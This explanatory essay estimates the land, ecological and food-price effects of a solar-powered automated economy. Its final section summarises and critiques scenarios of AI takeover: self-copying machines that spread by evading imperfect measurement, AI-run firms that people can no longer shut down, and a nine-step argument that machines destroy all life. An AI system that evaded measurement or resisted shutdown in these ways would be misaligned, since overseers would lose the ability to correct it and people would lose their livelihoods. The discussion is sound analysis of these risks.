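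American farmers already grow maize for ethanol, a car fuel, on almost as much land as the first terawatt would need. *Ecologically informed solar enables a sustainable energy transition in US croplands* puts the area at 123,000 square kilometres in 2022, which produced about 38 per cent of the country's maize harvest. Each hectare yielded ethanol containing about 31 MWh of energy a year, while solar panels at 8 watts per square metre would produce about 700 MWh. Replacing this maize with panels would reduce the food supply only slightly, mainly through the loss of the leftover grain that ethanol factories sell as animal feed.

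Producing 20 TW of electricity would take about 5 per cent of the area now used for farming. Binder assumes that electric equipment needs only a third as much energy as equipment that burns fuel, so this would do much more work than the 20 TW used today, which is mostly fuel. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024), a paper about whether astronomers could spot solar panels on other planets, calculates that panels on 3 per cent of the Earth's land could supply enough energy for 10 billion people to live comfortably. Meeting human demand alone would therefore leave most farmland untouched.

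At 500 TW, the panels would need more land than all present farms occupy, and nearly half of all ice-free land. If energy use grew at 0.45 a year, Binder's rate for a solar-powered economy before accounting for construction delays, it would rise from 20 TW to 500 TW in about seven years. In the last year alone, builders would have to cover about 23 million square kilometres, a third more than the area of Russia.

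### Mines, factories and roads

Mines take up little land. *A data-driven approach to mapping global commodity-specific mining land-use* (Maus, 2026) matches satellite maps of mines with records of what each one produces, and estimates their total area at about 146,000 square kilometres, or 0.1 per cent of ice-free land. WU Vienna's *Mining poses danger to the climate and biodiversity* reports about 100,000 square kilometres from an earlier map, and *Global mining footprint mapped from high-resolution satellite imagery* found 66,000 by tracing pits and waste heaps more tightly. Differences in method probably explain most of this gap. In the European Union, the 133 mining sites in *EuroMineNet* (2025) grew by only 7.6 per cent between 2015 and 2024.

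Coal and gold mines make up over 43 per cent of the area in Maus's data. A solar-powered machine economy would need little coal or gold, so its mines might spread more slowly than its output grew, although poorer copper ore would make them spread faster.

Data centres are also compact. One that used 1 GW on a site of 4 square kilometres would use 250 watts per square metre, about 30 times what the solar farm supplying it would produce per square metre. The next table is based on the assumptions that factories and data centres together use an average of 100 watts per square metre, that the world has 60 million kilometres of road with an average width of 10 metres, and that a machine economy using 20 TW would need as much land for roads and mines as people use today.

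| Use | Square kilometres at 20 TW | Square kilometres at 500 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 2.5 million | 62.5 million |
| Roads | 0.6 million | 15 million |
| Factories and data centres | 0.2 million | 5 million |
| Mines | 0.15 million | 3.6 million |
| Total | 3.45 million | 86 million |

The road figure for 500 TW is the least reliable, because machines could use each road more heavily or build factories closer together. Solar farms would still take about three-quarters of the total.

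### Reactors, roofs, deserts and the sea

A very large machine economy could use less land by replacing solar farms with nuclear reactors, but it would produce more heat. At 500 TW, the total land needed would fall from 86 million square kilometres to about 24 million, most of it roads. Reactors release about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, and at that scale the heat would eventually warm the Earth by about 2.5 °C.

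Solar panels on every suitable roof could produce 19,500 TWh a year, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds rooftop solar can deliver bulk of global electricity* (2025). That is about two-thirds of present electricity use but averages only 2.2 TW, less than half a per cent of 500 TW. *Global land and solar energy relationships for sustainability* finds that using roofs instead of open land increases the cost by between $34 per MWh in the United States and $51 in India.

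Deserts have much more room. At 8 watts per square metre, solar panels on the 28 million square kilometres of desert, rock and sand could supply 224 TW, although some of that land is too steep or too dark in winter. Floating panels on 1 per cent of the oceans could supply about 29 TW if they produced as much as panels on land, but they would have to withstand salt and storms.

Better panels also save land. Bolinger and Bolinger found that annual output per hectare rose by 25 to 33 per cent between 2011 and 2019, or about 3 per cent a year. But if an economy's energy use doubled every year, doubling the efficiency of its panels would offset only one year of growth in the land it needed.

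### Bardi's treeline

The chemist Ugo Bardi argues that machines powered by sunlight would compete with farmers for land. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with Anthropic's Claude, begins with a 1934 experiment in which the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of single-celled organisms in a flask with the same food, and one species died out. Bardi applies this to AI systems, which people copy when they work well and discard when they don't. He argues that these systems would cover land people need for crops with solar panels, so "humans risk being paneled out".

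Bardi doesn't expect this to happen everywhere. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and poorly in wet forests and at high latitudes. People could survive where panels work poorly, much as grass survives above the treeline because trees can't grow there. He estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. Because minerals are limited, he expects machines to put their panels where sunlight is strongest, and eventually to expand mostly in space.

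Gause's animals had no property rights or planning laws, so his flask is weak evidence that people would lose their fields. But Bardi's treeline is less secure than he suggests. A panel in cloudy northern Europe produces perhaps half as much as one in a desert, so it becomes worth installing once panels are cheap enough. Bolinger and Bolinger found that builders in the United States moved to less sunny areas as costs fell. Panels consist mainly of silicon and aluminium, which are abundant, so a mineral shortage might not keep them in the desert either. Automation would make panels cheaper still, so the treeline would move towards farms and forests as the best desert sites filled up.

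Many solar builders already prefer farmland because it is flat, sunny and close to power lines. Merheb and colleagues report that 59 per cent of existing or planned solar sites were on cropland. In the western United States, 38 per cent of the sites in the study of 719 plants had once been cropland. Marchand (2025) reports that an Italian study found that only 13 to 16 per cent of ground-mounted solar installations worldwide had displaced farmland. These studies used different samples and methods, so the true share is uncertain.

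### A hectare of panels and a hectare of wheat

Plants convert much less sunlight into energy people can use than solar panels do. In theory, most crops could store about 10 per cent of the light they absorb, according to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*. Real crops store far less, because they grow for only part of the year and often lack water or nutrients, and much of what they store is in roots and stems. A hectare of wheat that yields 3.7 tonnes, roughly the world average, contains about 15 MWh of food energy, while a hectare of solar panels produces about 700 MWh of electricity a year.

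That electricity sells for $21,000 at $30 per MWh, and the wheat for about $800 at $220 a tonne. This 26-fold gap overstates how much more a solar company could pay for the land, because panels cost far more than seed and fertiliser. Suppose each hectare of the solar farm costs $200,000 to build, repaid over 30 years at 6 per cent interest, and $3,500 a year to run.

| Per hectare per year | Solar farm | Wheat |
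|---|---|---|
| Sales | $21,000 | $800 |
| Costs other than land | $18,000 | $600 |
| Left to pay for land | $3,000 | $200 |

The solar company can still pay 15 times as much as the farmer, but it couldn't pay anything for the land if the price of electricity fell by 14 per cent. Prices tend to fall as solar farms spread, because the farms all produce the most electricity around midday. Automated factories could slow the fall by buying midday power. Cheaper panels would leave more money for land, but they would also encourage more companies to build solar farms, which would lower the price of electricity again unless suitable land was scarce.

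As fields disappeared, wheat would become more expensive and farmers could pay higher rents, which would limit the takeover of farmland. In this example, farmers could match the solar company's rent once wheat reached about $970 a tonne, more than four times its starting price. Long before then, many poor people would be unable to buy enough food.

Most fields could never earn the $3,000 because they are too far from a grid connection. A 100-hectare solar farm would have $300,000 a year left to pay for its land, but if it needed a 10-kilometre power line at $1 million per kilometre, repaying that cost would take over $700,000 a year. Larger solar farms can spread this cost, but they still have to wait for a connection. *Solar Deployment*, by twjohnso951, cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure that 956 GW of American solar projects were waiting for one at the end of 2024. Developers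 withdrew 77 per cent of the connection requests they made between 2000 and 2019 and completed only 13 per cent. Machine owners could avoid the queue by building factories beside the panels, which would make remote fields more valuable but would also make deserts easier to use.

### How automation could release farmland

Automation could also reduce the land needed for farming. Robots might raise yields by weeding and watering each plant separately, or by making intensive farming affordable in countries where yields are low. If yields rose by 1 per cent a year and people ate no more than they do now, a tenth of cropland would no longer be needed in about ten years. That is 1.6 million square kilometres, enough for 13 TW of solar power.

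UN statistics suggest that the world's total farmland peaked around 2000 and has since shrunk by about 2 per cent. Pasture shrank while cropland continued to expand. Countries define pasture differently, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The decline shows that food production can grow while farmland shrinks, but at this rate farming would release land far too slowly for an economy that doubled every year or two.

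Changes in diet could free much more land. Livestock and their feed occupy roughly three-quarters of farmland but provide less than a fifth of people's calories. Halving meat and dairy consumption might free about 15 million square kilometres, even after setting aside land for the extra crops people would eat instead. Much of the freed land is dry pasture, which is better suited to solar panels than to wheat.

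Factories could also make food from electricity by splitting water and feeding the hydrogen to bacteria, which become an edible powder rich in protein. A person needs about 1 MWh of food energy a year. If the process turned a fifth of its electricity into food, feeding 8.2 billion people would take 4.7 TW, or about 585,000 square kilometres of solar farms. That is slightly more than 1 per cent of present farmland. Companies make only small amounts of such food today, and nobody knows whether most people would want to eat it. The food would also become expensive if demand from machines raised the price of electricity.

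Farmers can also grow crops under and between solar panels, a practice called agrivoltaics. Merheb and colleagues collected 367 results from crops grown in various kinds of shade. Shade from panels tended to help crops in places hotter than about 25 °C, where it reduced heat stress and kept the soil moist. It helped less in cool places with little sun. But temperature explained only about a fifth of the variation in yields under panels, and almost 70 per cent of the agrivoltaic projects were in dry climates, so the results may not apply to most farms.

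If a shared field produces 80 per cent as much food as an ordinary farm and 60 per cent as much electricity as an ordinary solar farm, each hectare replaces 1.4 hectares of separate farms. But a solar company would need two-thirds more land to generate the same amount of electricity, so it would probably share a field only if sharing saved it money on rent or the law required it.

None of these changes guarantees that people or wild species would get the land, because a farmer who no longer needs a field can sell it to a factory owner.

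### From local to global competition

Competition for land becomes serious in some countries at a much smaller scale of production than it does globally. Merheb and colleagues estimate that Britain, Germany and Japan would each need over 40 per cent of their land to get all their present energy from solar farms, while some countries in Africa and the Americas would need less than 5 per cent. A crowded country can import food or electricity as long as other countries have some to spare. The competition becomes global when exporters lose so much cropland that imports become expensive everywhere.

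Losing a tenth of the world's cropland would raise food prices by about a third if each 1 per cent rise in prices made up for the loss of only 0.3 per cent of the food supply. The response would be this small because people have to eat and new fields take time to prepare.

The amount of solar power that would take a tenth of cropland depends on where companies build:

| Where companies put the panels | Solar power that would take a tenth of cropland |
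|---|---|
| Only on cropland | 13 TW |
| 59 per cent on cropland | 22 TW |
| 13 to 16 per cent on cropland | 80 to 100 TW |
| In deserts first, then on cropland | About 240 TW |

Solar power now generates an average of about 0.3 TW, so its effect on world food supplies is tiny. McGill University's *Making solar power's land use more efficient* reports that even generating enough solar power to reach net-zero emissions would need "a negligible amount of land globally", though it could do substantial damage in particular places.

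A machine economy that used as much energy as people do today could therefore begin to raise food prices worldwide if it built on farmland, but it would have plenty of room elsewhere. Planning rules that kept panels off cropland could postpone global competition until energy use was about ten times its present level. Such rules would no longer be enough at 500 TW, because panels producing 8 watts per square metre would fill every desert and pasture and still need another 2.5 million square kilometres of cropland or forest.

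## Effects on other species and their habitats

Keeping solar farms in deserts would protect people's food supply, but other species live in deserts. When developers built the Ivanpah solar plant in California's Mojave Desert, they first had to find and move threatened desert tortoises, because American law protects the species. The tortoises had no other protection, since animals cannot own land or compete with a power company to buy it.

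### Species without property or income

Wild species would get none of the property, pensions or dividends that could support people without wages. Their habitat survives only where people pay for it, protect it by law, or have no better use for it.

Suppose a conservation trust raises $2 million a year and rents marshland at $200 a hectare, which is what the wheat farmer in the earlier example could pay. It can protect 10,000 hectares. If solar companies bid the rent up to $3,000, the same $2 million would protect only 667. Donors who owned shares in the machines might give 15 times as much, which would be enough to protect all 10,000 hectares again. But if people received only 1 per cent of all income, they would have to pay for their homes, food and nature reserves out of that 1 per cent.

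The trust could escape rising rents by buying the marsh, though it would then have to turn down larger offers every year. Governments can also give nature its own legal status. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two guardians to act for it. Even this protection depends on people, because a later parliament could repeal the law.

### Causes of biodiversity loss so far

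Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, screened more than 45,000 studies and kept the 163 that compared at least two causes of loss, so that a cause wouldn't rank highly just because many scientists study it. Changes in land and sea use ranked first, followed by direct exploitation (mostly fishing, hunting, logging and wildlife trade), then pollution, with climate change and invasive species last. The difference between land and sea use and exploitation was not statistically significant, and in the oceans exploitation ranked first and climate change second.

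Nearly 30 per cent of the individual comparisons contradicted the overall ranking. Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn't matter*, argue that such rankings are of little use to conservation and might mislead policymakers. The rankings are also a poor guide to the effects of an automated economy. Most of the studies covered only the period since 1970, when land-use change mainly meant more crops and livestock. Machines would clear land for solar panels and roads instead, and they have no need to hunt or fish.

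Habitat loss and degradation affect more than 80 per cent of the world's threatened mammals, birds, amphibians and plants, according to *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship*. Construction can also damage habitat by cutting it into pieces, even if it covers little of the land. In one of its calculations, *Combined impacts of deforestation and wildlife trade on tropical biodiversity* leaves out protected forest within 5 kilometres of an edge, to allow for hunting and trapping. In a square park 20 kilometres on each side, only the middle 100 of its 400 square kilometres are more than 5 kilometres from an edge. Two roads that take up less than 1 square kilometre could divide the park into four equal squares. If hunters use those roads, no part of the park is more than 5 kilometres from an edge or a road.

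Taking water can have a similarly disproportionate effect. Suppose 100 units of water flow down a river each year and farms and towns have rights to 80, leaving 20 for the fish. In a dry year only 85 units arrive. If the users still take 80, the fish get 5, so a 15 per cent fall in the flow reduces the water left for them by 75 per cent. A factory that bought rights to another 5 units would dry up the river in such a year. Farmers already withdraw about five times as much water as they did a century ago, and the world's irrigated area doubled in 50 years, according to figures that Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013) cite in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*.

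Pollution and climate change affect species even where nobody wants to build. Krausmann and colleagues also report that people have doubled the amount of reactive nitrogen in the environment, largely through fertiliser. Some of it washes into lakes and seas, where it feeds algae whose decay uses up the oxygen that fish need. About 84 per cent of the world's coral reefs were exposed to enough heat to cause bleaching in an episode that began in 2023, according to *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?*. A machine economy could harm reefs by warming the sea, even if it used no coastline and the reefs were in nature reserves.

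### Human appropriation of plant growth

Nearly all animals and fungi live on net primary production (NPP), the growth that plants have left after their own respiration. Human appropriation of net primary production, or HANPP, measures how much of it people take or prevent:

HANPP = harvest + plant growth lost through land use

Suppose a forest would add 100 tonnes of carbon a year in new growth. Farmers replace it with a field that adds 80 tonnes, and they harvest 60. Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) is the 60 tonnes harvested plus the 20 tonnes of lost growth, or 80 per cent of what the forest would have grown. Other species have the remaining 20 tonnes to live on.

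Suppose the farmers use more fertiliser, so that the field adds 110 tonnes, and still harvest 60. The growth lost is then −10, so HANPP falls to 50 per cent. But few forest species could use the extra growth, because it consists of crop stems and roots in a field that farmers plough and spray. HANPP is therefore a better measure of how much food is left for wild species than of how many species can live there.

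Krausmann and colleagues estimate that HANPP rose from 13 per cent of potential plant growth on land in 1910 to 25 per cent in 2005. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest estimate, 19 per cent for 2020. The lower figure doesn't show that HANPP fell, because the methods differ. For example, Matej and colleagues assume a lower feed intake for cattle than earlier studies did. Their regional figures range from 13 per cent in Russia and Central Asia to 36 per cent in Europe. They also find that the world's cropland now produces about 10 per cent more plant growth than natural vegetation would, so the flaw in the fertiliser example affects the real totals.

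Kastner, Matej and colleagues (2021) found in *Land use intensification increasingly drives the spatiotemporal patterns* that using land more intensively has become a more important cause of rising human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) than the spread of farms and towns, so a map of farmland would not show much of this change.

Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025), in *Breaching planetary boundaries*, combined HANPP with a measure of ecological disruption. They conclude that 60 per cent of the world's land is past the point where ecosystems start to degrade, and that 38 per cent is at high risk. Both percentages depend on the thresholds they chose by comparing the two measures with other indicators of ecosystem health.

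### Weighing mammals and concrete

In the 1850s the world's wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where several of the researchers work, puts wild mammals at 60 million tonnes, so their share of total mammal mass has fallen from about half to 5 per cent.

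Researchers have to estimate the total mass of wild mammals, and they disagree about how to do it. Critics of an earlier census used local population densities to calculate that just 158 species weighed 55 million tonnes. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered that ten species made up about 85 per cent of that weight, and that the method implied far larger populations than most experts accept. Estimates for earlier periods are even less certain. Our World in Data reports a fall of roughly 85 per cent over 100,000 years, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who cite such figures have largely ignored the uncertainty in the starting point.

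Competition for land explains only part of the long decline in wild mammals. Their total mass fell by about 140 million tonnes after 1850, while that of people and livestock rose by about 900 million. Most of that gain came from farmers growing more food rather than taking it from wild animals. Whalers also killed a large share of wild mammals by weight without clearing land.

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, compared the mass of buildings, roads and machines with that of all living things. They estimated that living things weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes, excluding water, and that human-made mass would overtake them in 2020, give or take six years. Human-made mass, most of which is concrete and aggregates such as gravel, had been doubling about every 20 years. Leaving out waste makes the crossover later, according to Scientific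 American (2020), which adds that the mass of plants has roughly halved since farming began.

The comparison shows how much people have built, but ecosystems don't change in any particular way when the two masses become equal. Mass is also a poor measure of harm to wildlife. Farms occupy almost 50 times as much land as towns and cities but add little to human-made mass, because fields contain little concrete. If a machine economy built tall factories in a few places, human-made mass could increase greatly while most habitats stayed intact. Covering a savanna with thin solar panels would add less mass but do more damage to habitats.

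### Mines and power stations in biodiverse places

Mines cover only about a thousandth of the world's ice-free land, but Pan, Raes and colleagues (2026), in *Post-2020 conservation priorities are threatened by global mining*, found that 34 per cent of the mined area lies in zones that conservation organisations treat as priorities. The mined area overlaps the ranges of 2,311 species. Of these, 1,057 are threatened with extinction, which is about 9 per cent of all threatened land vertebrates and plants.

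A mine that overlaps a species' range doesn't necessarily endanger the species. A pit of 10 square kilometres would take up a ten-thousandth of the range of a bird that lives across 100,000 square kilometres, but it could destroy the only habitat of a snail species. Mines also pollute rivers and bring in roads and hunters. When Pan and colleagues assumed that mines destroyed all habitat within 5 kilometres, the affected area in priority zones grew 28 to 55 times. That assumption is a worst case, since some wildlife survives near most mines.

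In *Renewable energy production will exacerbate mining threats to biodiversity*, Sonter, Dade and colleagues (2020) estimate that mining potentially influences 50 million square kilometres, well over 300 times the area of the mines, and find that 8 per cent of this area coincides with protected areas. The estimate helps show where to look for damage, but most of the 50 million square kilometres shows no sign of a mine.

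Mines in poorer countries and under less effective governments were more likely to overlap priority zones. Pan and colleagues also identify 12 million square kilometres in these zones where companies might one day mine metals. At present rates of mining, companies will leave most of that land alone, but they would have much more reason to mine it if an automated economy had exhausted the best ores elsewhere.

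Rehbein and colleagues (2020) reported that about 2,200 large solar, wind and hydroelectric plants were also operating in important conservation areas. But Dunnett and colleagues (2022) predicted where developers would build wind and solar farms next and found little overlap with areas that are priorities for conservation. At the scale they now plan, developers have plenty of sites outside these areas, just as they have plenty outside cropland.

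### Estimating extinctions from habitat loss

Larger areas usually contain more species, though doubling the area doesn't double the number. Ecologists describe this with the species–area relation:

S = cA^z

In the formula S = cA^z, S is the number of species, A is the area of habitat, c depends on the kind of place and species, and z measures how quickly the number of species rises with area. Suppose a forest covers 10,000 square kilometres, c is 100 and z is 0.25. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, so the forest has 1,000 species. If loggers clear half of it, the formula gives 841 species, so 159 eventually disappear, or 16 per cent. Clearing half of the remaining forest removes 16 per cent of the surviving species and leaves 707.

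The constant c cancels out when only the proportion lost matters:

share of species lost = 1 − (habitat left / original habitat)^z

The lower and upper values of z in the table come from *Combined impacts of deforestation and wildlife trade on tropical biodiversity*, which uses them for forests in Southeast Asia.

| Habitat lost | Species lost if z = 0.18 | If z = 0.25 | If z = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
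| 25% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| 50% | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| 90% | 34% | 44% | 55% |
| 99% | 56% | 68% | 80% |

Clearing a given area of habitat appears to eliminate more species when less habitat remains. Increasing the share of a forest that has been cleared from 90 to 99 per cent removes only 9 per cent of the original forest, but eliminates more species than clearing the first half did.

These figures can be too high because some species live in farmland, gardens or plantations, which the formula treats as empty. The curve can also exaggerate losses because ecologists count a species as soon as they find one member, but the species dies out only when every place it lives is cleared. Two critics, He and Hubbell, concluded from this that the method always overestimates extinction. *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss* disputes that it always does, because the result depends on how species'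 ranges are arranged. At large scales, losing habitat from the edges inward removed more species than losing the same area from the middle outward.

Mistakes about the original area also change the predicted loss. If loggers clear 9 square kilometres of a 100-square-kilometre forest, the formula predicts that 2.3 per cent of species will be lost. An ecologist who thought the forest covered only 49 square kilometres would predict 5 per cent, as the calculations in *Application of fundamental equations to species−area theory* show.

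The formula can also underestimate species loss. It uses only total area, so it misses the effect of cutting a forest into pieces. *Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes* lists this among the formula's main limitations. The formula also leaves out hunting, pollution and warming, and it doesn't predict when species will die out. A population of 50 animals in a small wood may last for decades before a disease or a bad winter kills the last of them. Ecologists call these delayed losses an extinction debt. If builders counted species after five years of rapid growth, their count would include many that were already unlikely to survive.

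Recorded extinctions provide only a weak check on estimated extinction rates. Bellard and colleagues count more than 900 recorded extinctions since 1500. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* puts the present rate at 100 to 1,000 times a natural rate of 0.1 to 1 extinction per million species per year. If there are 8 million species, that means 80 to 8,000 extinctions a year. Most of those species would have no scientific name, so nobody would record their loss.

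### Whether growth has to harm wildlife

Decoupling means that an economy grows faster than the damage it does. It is relative if the damage still rises and absolute if the damage falls. Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) is a clear case of relative decoupling. It roughly doubled between 1910 and 2005, while the human population almost quadrupled and economic output rose more than 17-fold.

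Krausmann and colleagues attribute most of the fall in HANPP per dollar to the shrinking share of food and timber in the economy. Better crop yields and fossil fuels also helped. Coal and oil replaced firewood, and tractors replaced horses and oxen. In Austria before 1950, draught animals needed 15 to 20 per cent of all farmland.

Burning plants instead of fossil fuels could reverse part of this gain. Krausmann and colleagues project that HANPP would reach 27 to 29 per cent in 2050 if past trends continued, but 44 per cent if the world also grew another 250 exajoules of bioenergy a year. Solar farms producing 8 watts per square metre would need about 1 million square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of ice-free land, to supply the same energy. The choice of energy source could therefore affect wild species more than several decades of ordinary economic growth.

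Material use has followed economic growth more closely than land use has. The UN Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* reports that people extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and now extract more than 100 billion tonnes a year. World output grew more than fourfold over roughly the same period, so the amount of material used per dollar of output fell, but not by much. The report projects that extraction will rise by about 60 per cent between 2020 and 2060 if policies don't change.

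A country can appear to use fewer materials by importing finished goods. Its material footprint corrects for this by counting all the raw materials that miners, loggers and farmers extract anywhere in the world to supply its consumers. Wiedmann and colleagues (2015) found that when a country's GDP was 10 per cent higher, its material footprint was on average about 6 per cent higher. Several rich countries that seemed to have cut their material use had mostly moved the extraction abroad.

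Haberl and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies of decoupling. Relative decoupling was common, but they found few cases of long-lasting absolute decoupling, mostly in the carbon emissions of some rich countries. This doesn't prove that growth must increase harm, because few governments have tried hard to reduce their use of materials, and the tonnage of materials such as concrete is a poor measure of the effect on habitat.

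An automated economy's rate of growth is a bigger obstacle. If output grew at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, damage per unit of output would have to fall by 45 per cent a year to keep total damage constant. One measure of that damage, human appropriation of net primary production per dollar of output, fell by only about 2 per cent a year over the twentieth century.

### Forest recovery and damage abroad

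Forests have returned in many richer places. They covered perhaps a third of Vermont in the middle of the nineteenth century and cover about three-quarters of it today, because farmers moved to better soils farther west. In the industrial West, human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) levelled off at about 23 per cent in the 1980s while economies kept growing. After the Soviet system collapsed and many farms closed, HANPP in the region fell from 22 to 16 per cent.

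Some of this recovery moved the damage elsewhere. Meyfroidt and colleagues (2010) studied developing countries where forests had started to expand, and estimated that extra imports of wood and crops offset 74 per cent of the reforested area. After subtracting the countries' own exports of farm products, they put the offset at 22 per cent over the whole period and 52 per cent in the last five years. So part of the recovery was real, but that share fell over time. The recovery in the industrial West is harder to explain this way, because the region exports large amounts of food.

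Growing meat from cells could free far more land. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* cites a study in which it frees up to 99 per cent of the land that meat production now uses. According to the paper, wildlife would probably benefit, because a shortage of land doesn't seem to limit human population growth. But solar companies might buy the old pastures first.

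### Protected areas and rising land values

Governments protect about 17 per cent of the world's land in some form, and most have agreed to a target of 30 per cent by 2030. The quality of protection varies widely. In Zambia's national parks, the total weight of large mammals was 74 per cent below what the land could support, according to *Underperformance of African Protected Area Networks* (2014). Areas with money from businesses or charities had almost seven times the biomass of wild grazing and browsing animals per square kilometre as areas without it. Donors may have picked better areas, but their money may also have helped by paying for rangers and fences.

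The past success of protected areas is also hard to judge, because governments tend to protect land that few people want. Joppa and Pfaff (2009) found that protected areas in most countries are on higher, steeper land, farther from roads and cities. In Costa Rica, Andam and colleagues (2008) compared protected forests with similar unprotected ones, and estimated that people would have cleared only about a tenth of the protected forest if it had been left unprotected.

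Some governments have reduced protection for land when it became valuable. Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019) counted 3,749 decisions by governments between 1892 and 2018 to shrink, weaken or abolish protected areas. These removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and loosened the rules on another 1.7 million. Industrial-scale extraction and development accounted for 62 per cent of the decisions. The area that lost protection entirely equals only about 2 per cent of the land protected today, so most reserves have lasted, though most have never had a wealthy bidder for their land.

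Suppose a country has a 100,000-hectare park. If farmers would pay $200 a hectare in annual rent, keeping the park costs the country $20 million a year. If solar companies would pay $3,000 a hectare, it costs $300 million. A government that taxed land rents could easily afford this, because its revenue from all other land would rise too. Whether it kept the park would depend on how much voters cared about it and whether the owners of the machines had more influence than the voters.

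### From measured losses to an automated economy

The decline in wild mammals, the rise in HANPP and the damage around mines have already happened, and nearly all of these changes come from people feeding and supplying themselves. No ecologist has measured the effects of an economy that exists mainly to build more machines, so any estimate of those effects has to extrapolate today's relationships far beyond the data.

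At 500 TW, the solar-powered economy in the previous section would occupy 86 million square kilometres, two-thirds of all ice-free land. If all ice-free land were one continuous, untouched habitat, losing that much of it would eventually eliminate about 24 per cent of its species, according to the species–area formula with z at 0.25. But farms already cover more than a third of ice-free land, and a rainforest contains far more species than a desert of the same size. The loss could be well below 24 per cent if builders used farmland and deserts, or well above it if they cleared tropical forests. The calculation also leaves out the effects of heat and pollution.

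At a smaller scale, automation could be very good for wildlife. If factories made all food from electricity, they would need about 0.6 million square kilometres of solar farms in place of today's 48 million square kilometres of farmland. A machine economy that used 20 TW would need another 3.45 million. Even if all these solar farms stood on former farmland, about 44 million square kilometres would be free for forests and grassland, several times the area of Canada.

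But if the machine economy kept growing, it would need all the freed land once it reached about 275 TW. At Binder's solar growth rate of 0.45 a year, growing from 20 TW to 275 TW would take less than six years, too little time for most of the new forests to grow much taller than a person.

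## Growth without market restraint, and growth off Earth

A national park protects tortoises only if builders obey the law, and a dividend from land rents supports people only if landowners pay the tax. Machines might also gain resources without outbidding anyone, by copying themselves faster than others or by taking what they need.

### Ely and Szentes's self-copying machines

Even without laws, markets might restrain machines that use resources to copy themselves, because firms want machines that make things they can sell. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes tested this idea with a model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the model, machines use a fixed supply of electricity to produce either more machines or goods for people. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets. The machine's software determines how many copies it makes before it starts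 making goods, and every copy runs the same software.

Suppose 100 machines each last a year and together make 200 units of output in that time. Replacing them takes 100 units, and people get the other 100. A software error then creates a machine that makes an average of 1.1 copies of itself instead of one. If one machine in a million has the error and firms treat all machines alike, there will be as many faulty machines as normal ones after about 145 generations. As the total number of machines grows, each gets less electricity and makes less. With 300 machines, output might be 300 units, 50 per cent more than before, but replacing the machines would take all of it and leave nothing for people.

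The market can keep machines that make extra copies of themselves from taking over if buyers can see exactly how every machine behaves. Nobody pays for the extra copies, so firms lose money on these machines and give them less electricity until they disappear. They take over if buyers can't tell them apart from other machines.

Ely and Szentes also prove that greedy machines take over if buyers have a measurement of how many copies each machine makes, however accurate it is, unless it is perfect. A machine that makes h copies leaves, on average, at least

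h × (chance that its measurement looks normal)

Suppose the measurement can be wrong by up to a tenth of a machine, and large errors are rarer than small ones. A machine that makes 1.01 copies might then look abnormal only 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if buyers destroyed all its copies whenever that happened, it would leave an average of 1.005 copies, so its descendants would still spread.

They would spread very slowly, though. Starting from one in a million, they would need about 2,800 generations to become as numerous as the normal machines. With measurements ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading type would need about 280,000 generations. The theorem doesn't specify how long the takeover lasts, and if a generation took a year, people would have plenty of time to fix the software. The proof also assumes that errors near the maximum size are extremely rare. If errors of every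 size were equally likely, buyers would catch slightly greedy machines much more often, and the proof would fail for accurate measurements.

The final state of the model is also odd because the people who own the electricity keep supplying all of it even though it is free and they earn nothing. Ely and Szentes assume that people can unplug the machines, but the owners in their model have no reason to do so. Real owners would have a strong reason to unplug them if they were going hungry.

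Firms run by AI could cause a similar outcome without copying errors. In a 2021 essay, Andrew Critch described how autonomous corporations like those in *ARCHES* might take over, a scenario he called the production web. In this scenario, firms replace their managers with AI because it makes decisions faster, and firms that keep human managers lose business. None of the automated firms plans harm, but by the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down.

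The production web is a story, so it gives no rates or quantities. A government that could still fine or close any firm could stop the web by enforcing ordinary pollution laws. The story therefore depends on governments becoming too slow, or too reliant on the firms, to enforce those laws.

### Substrate-needs convergence in nine steps

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen's theory of substrate-needs convergence goes much further. A substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon or living tissue. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, nobody could ever build a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with life. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary Ellen helped edit, gives the argument in nine steps. The argument concerns a superintelligence, an AI powerful enough to shape world events, whose original goals may be good.

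1. No system can sense and predict everything about its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself therefore has effects that even the AI running it did not foresee.
3. Some of these effects make parts of the machinery grow more than the AI intended.
4. Natural selection makes those parts more common.
5. No system could have enough control to prevent this.
6. Parts that serve their own growth gradually replace parts that serve the AI's original goals.
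7. Silicon machines and living things need incompatible conditions.
8. Machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machines eventually destroy all life as a side effect of their expansion.

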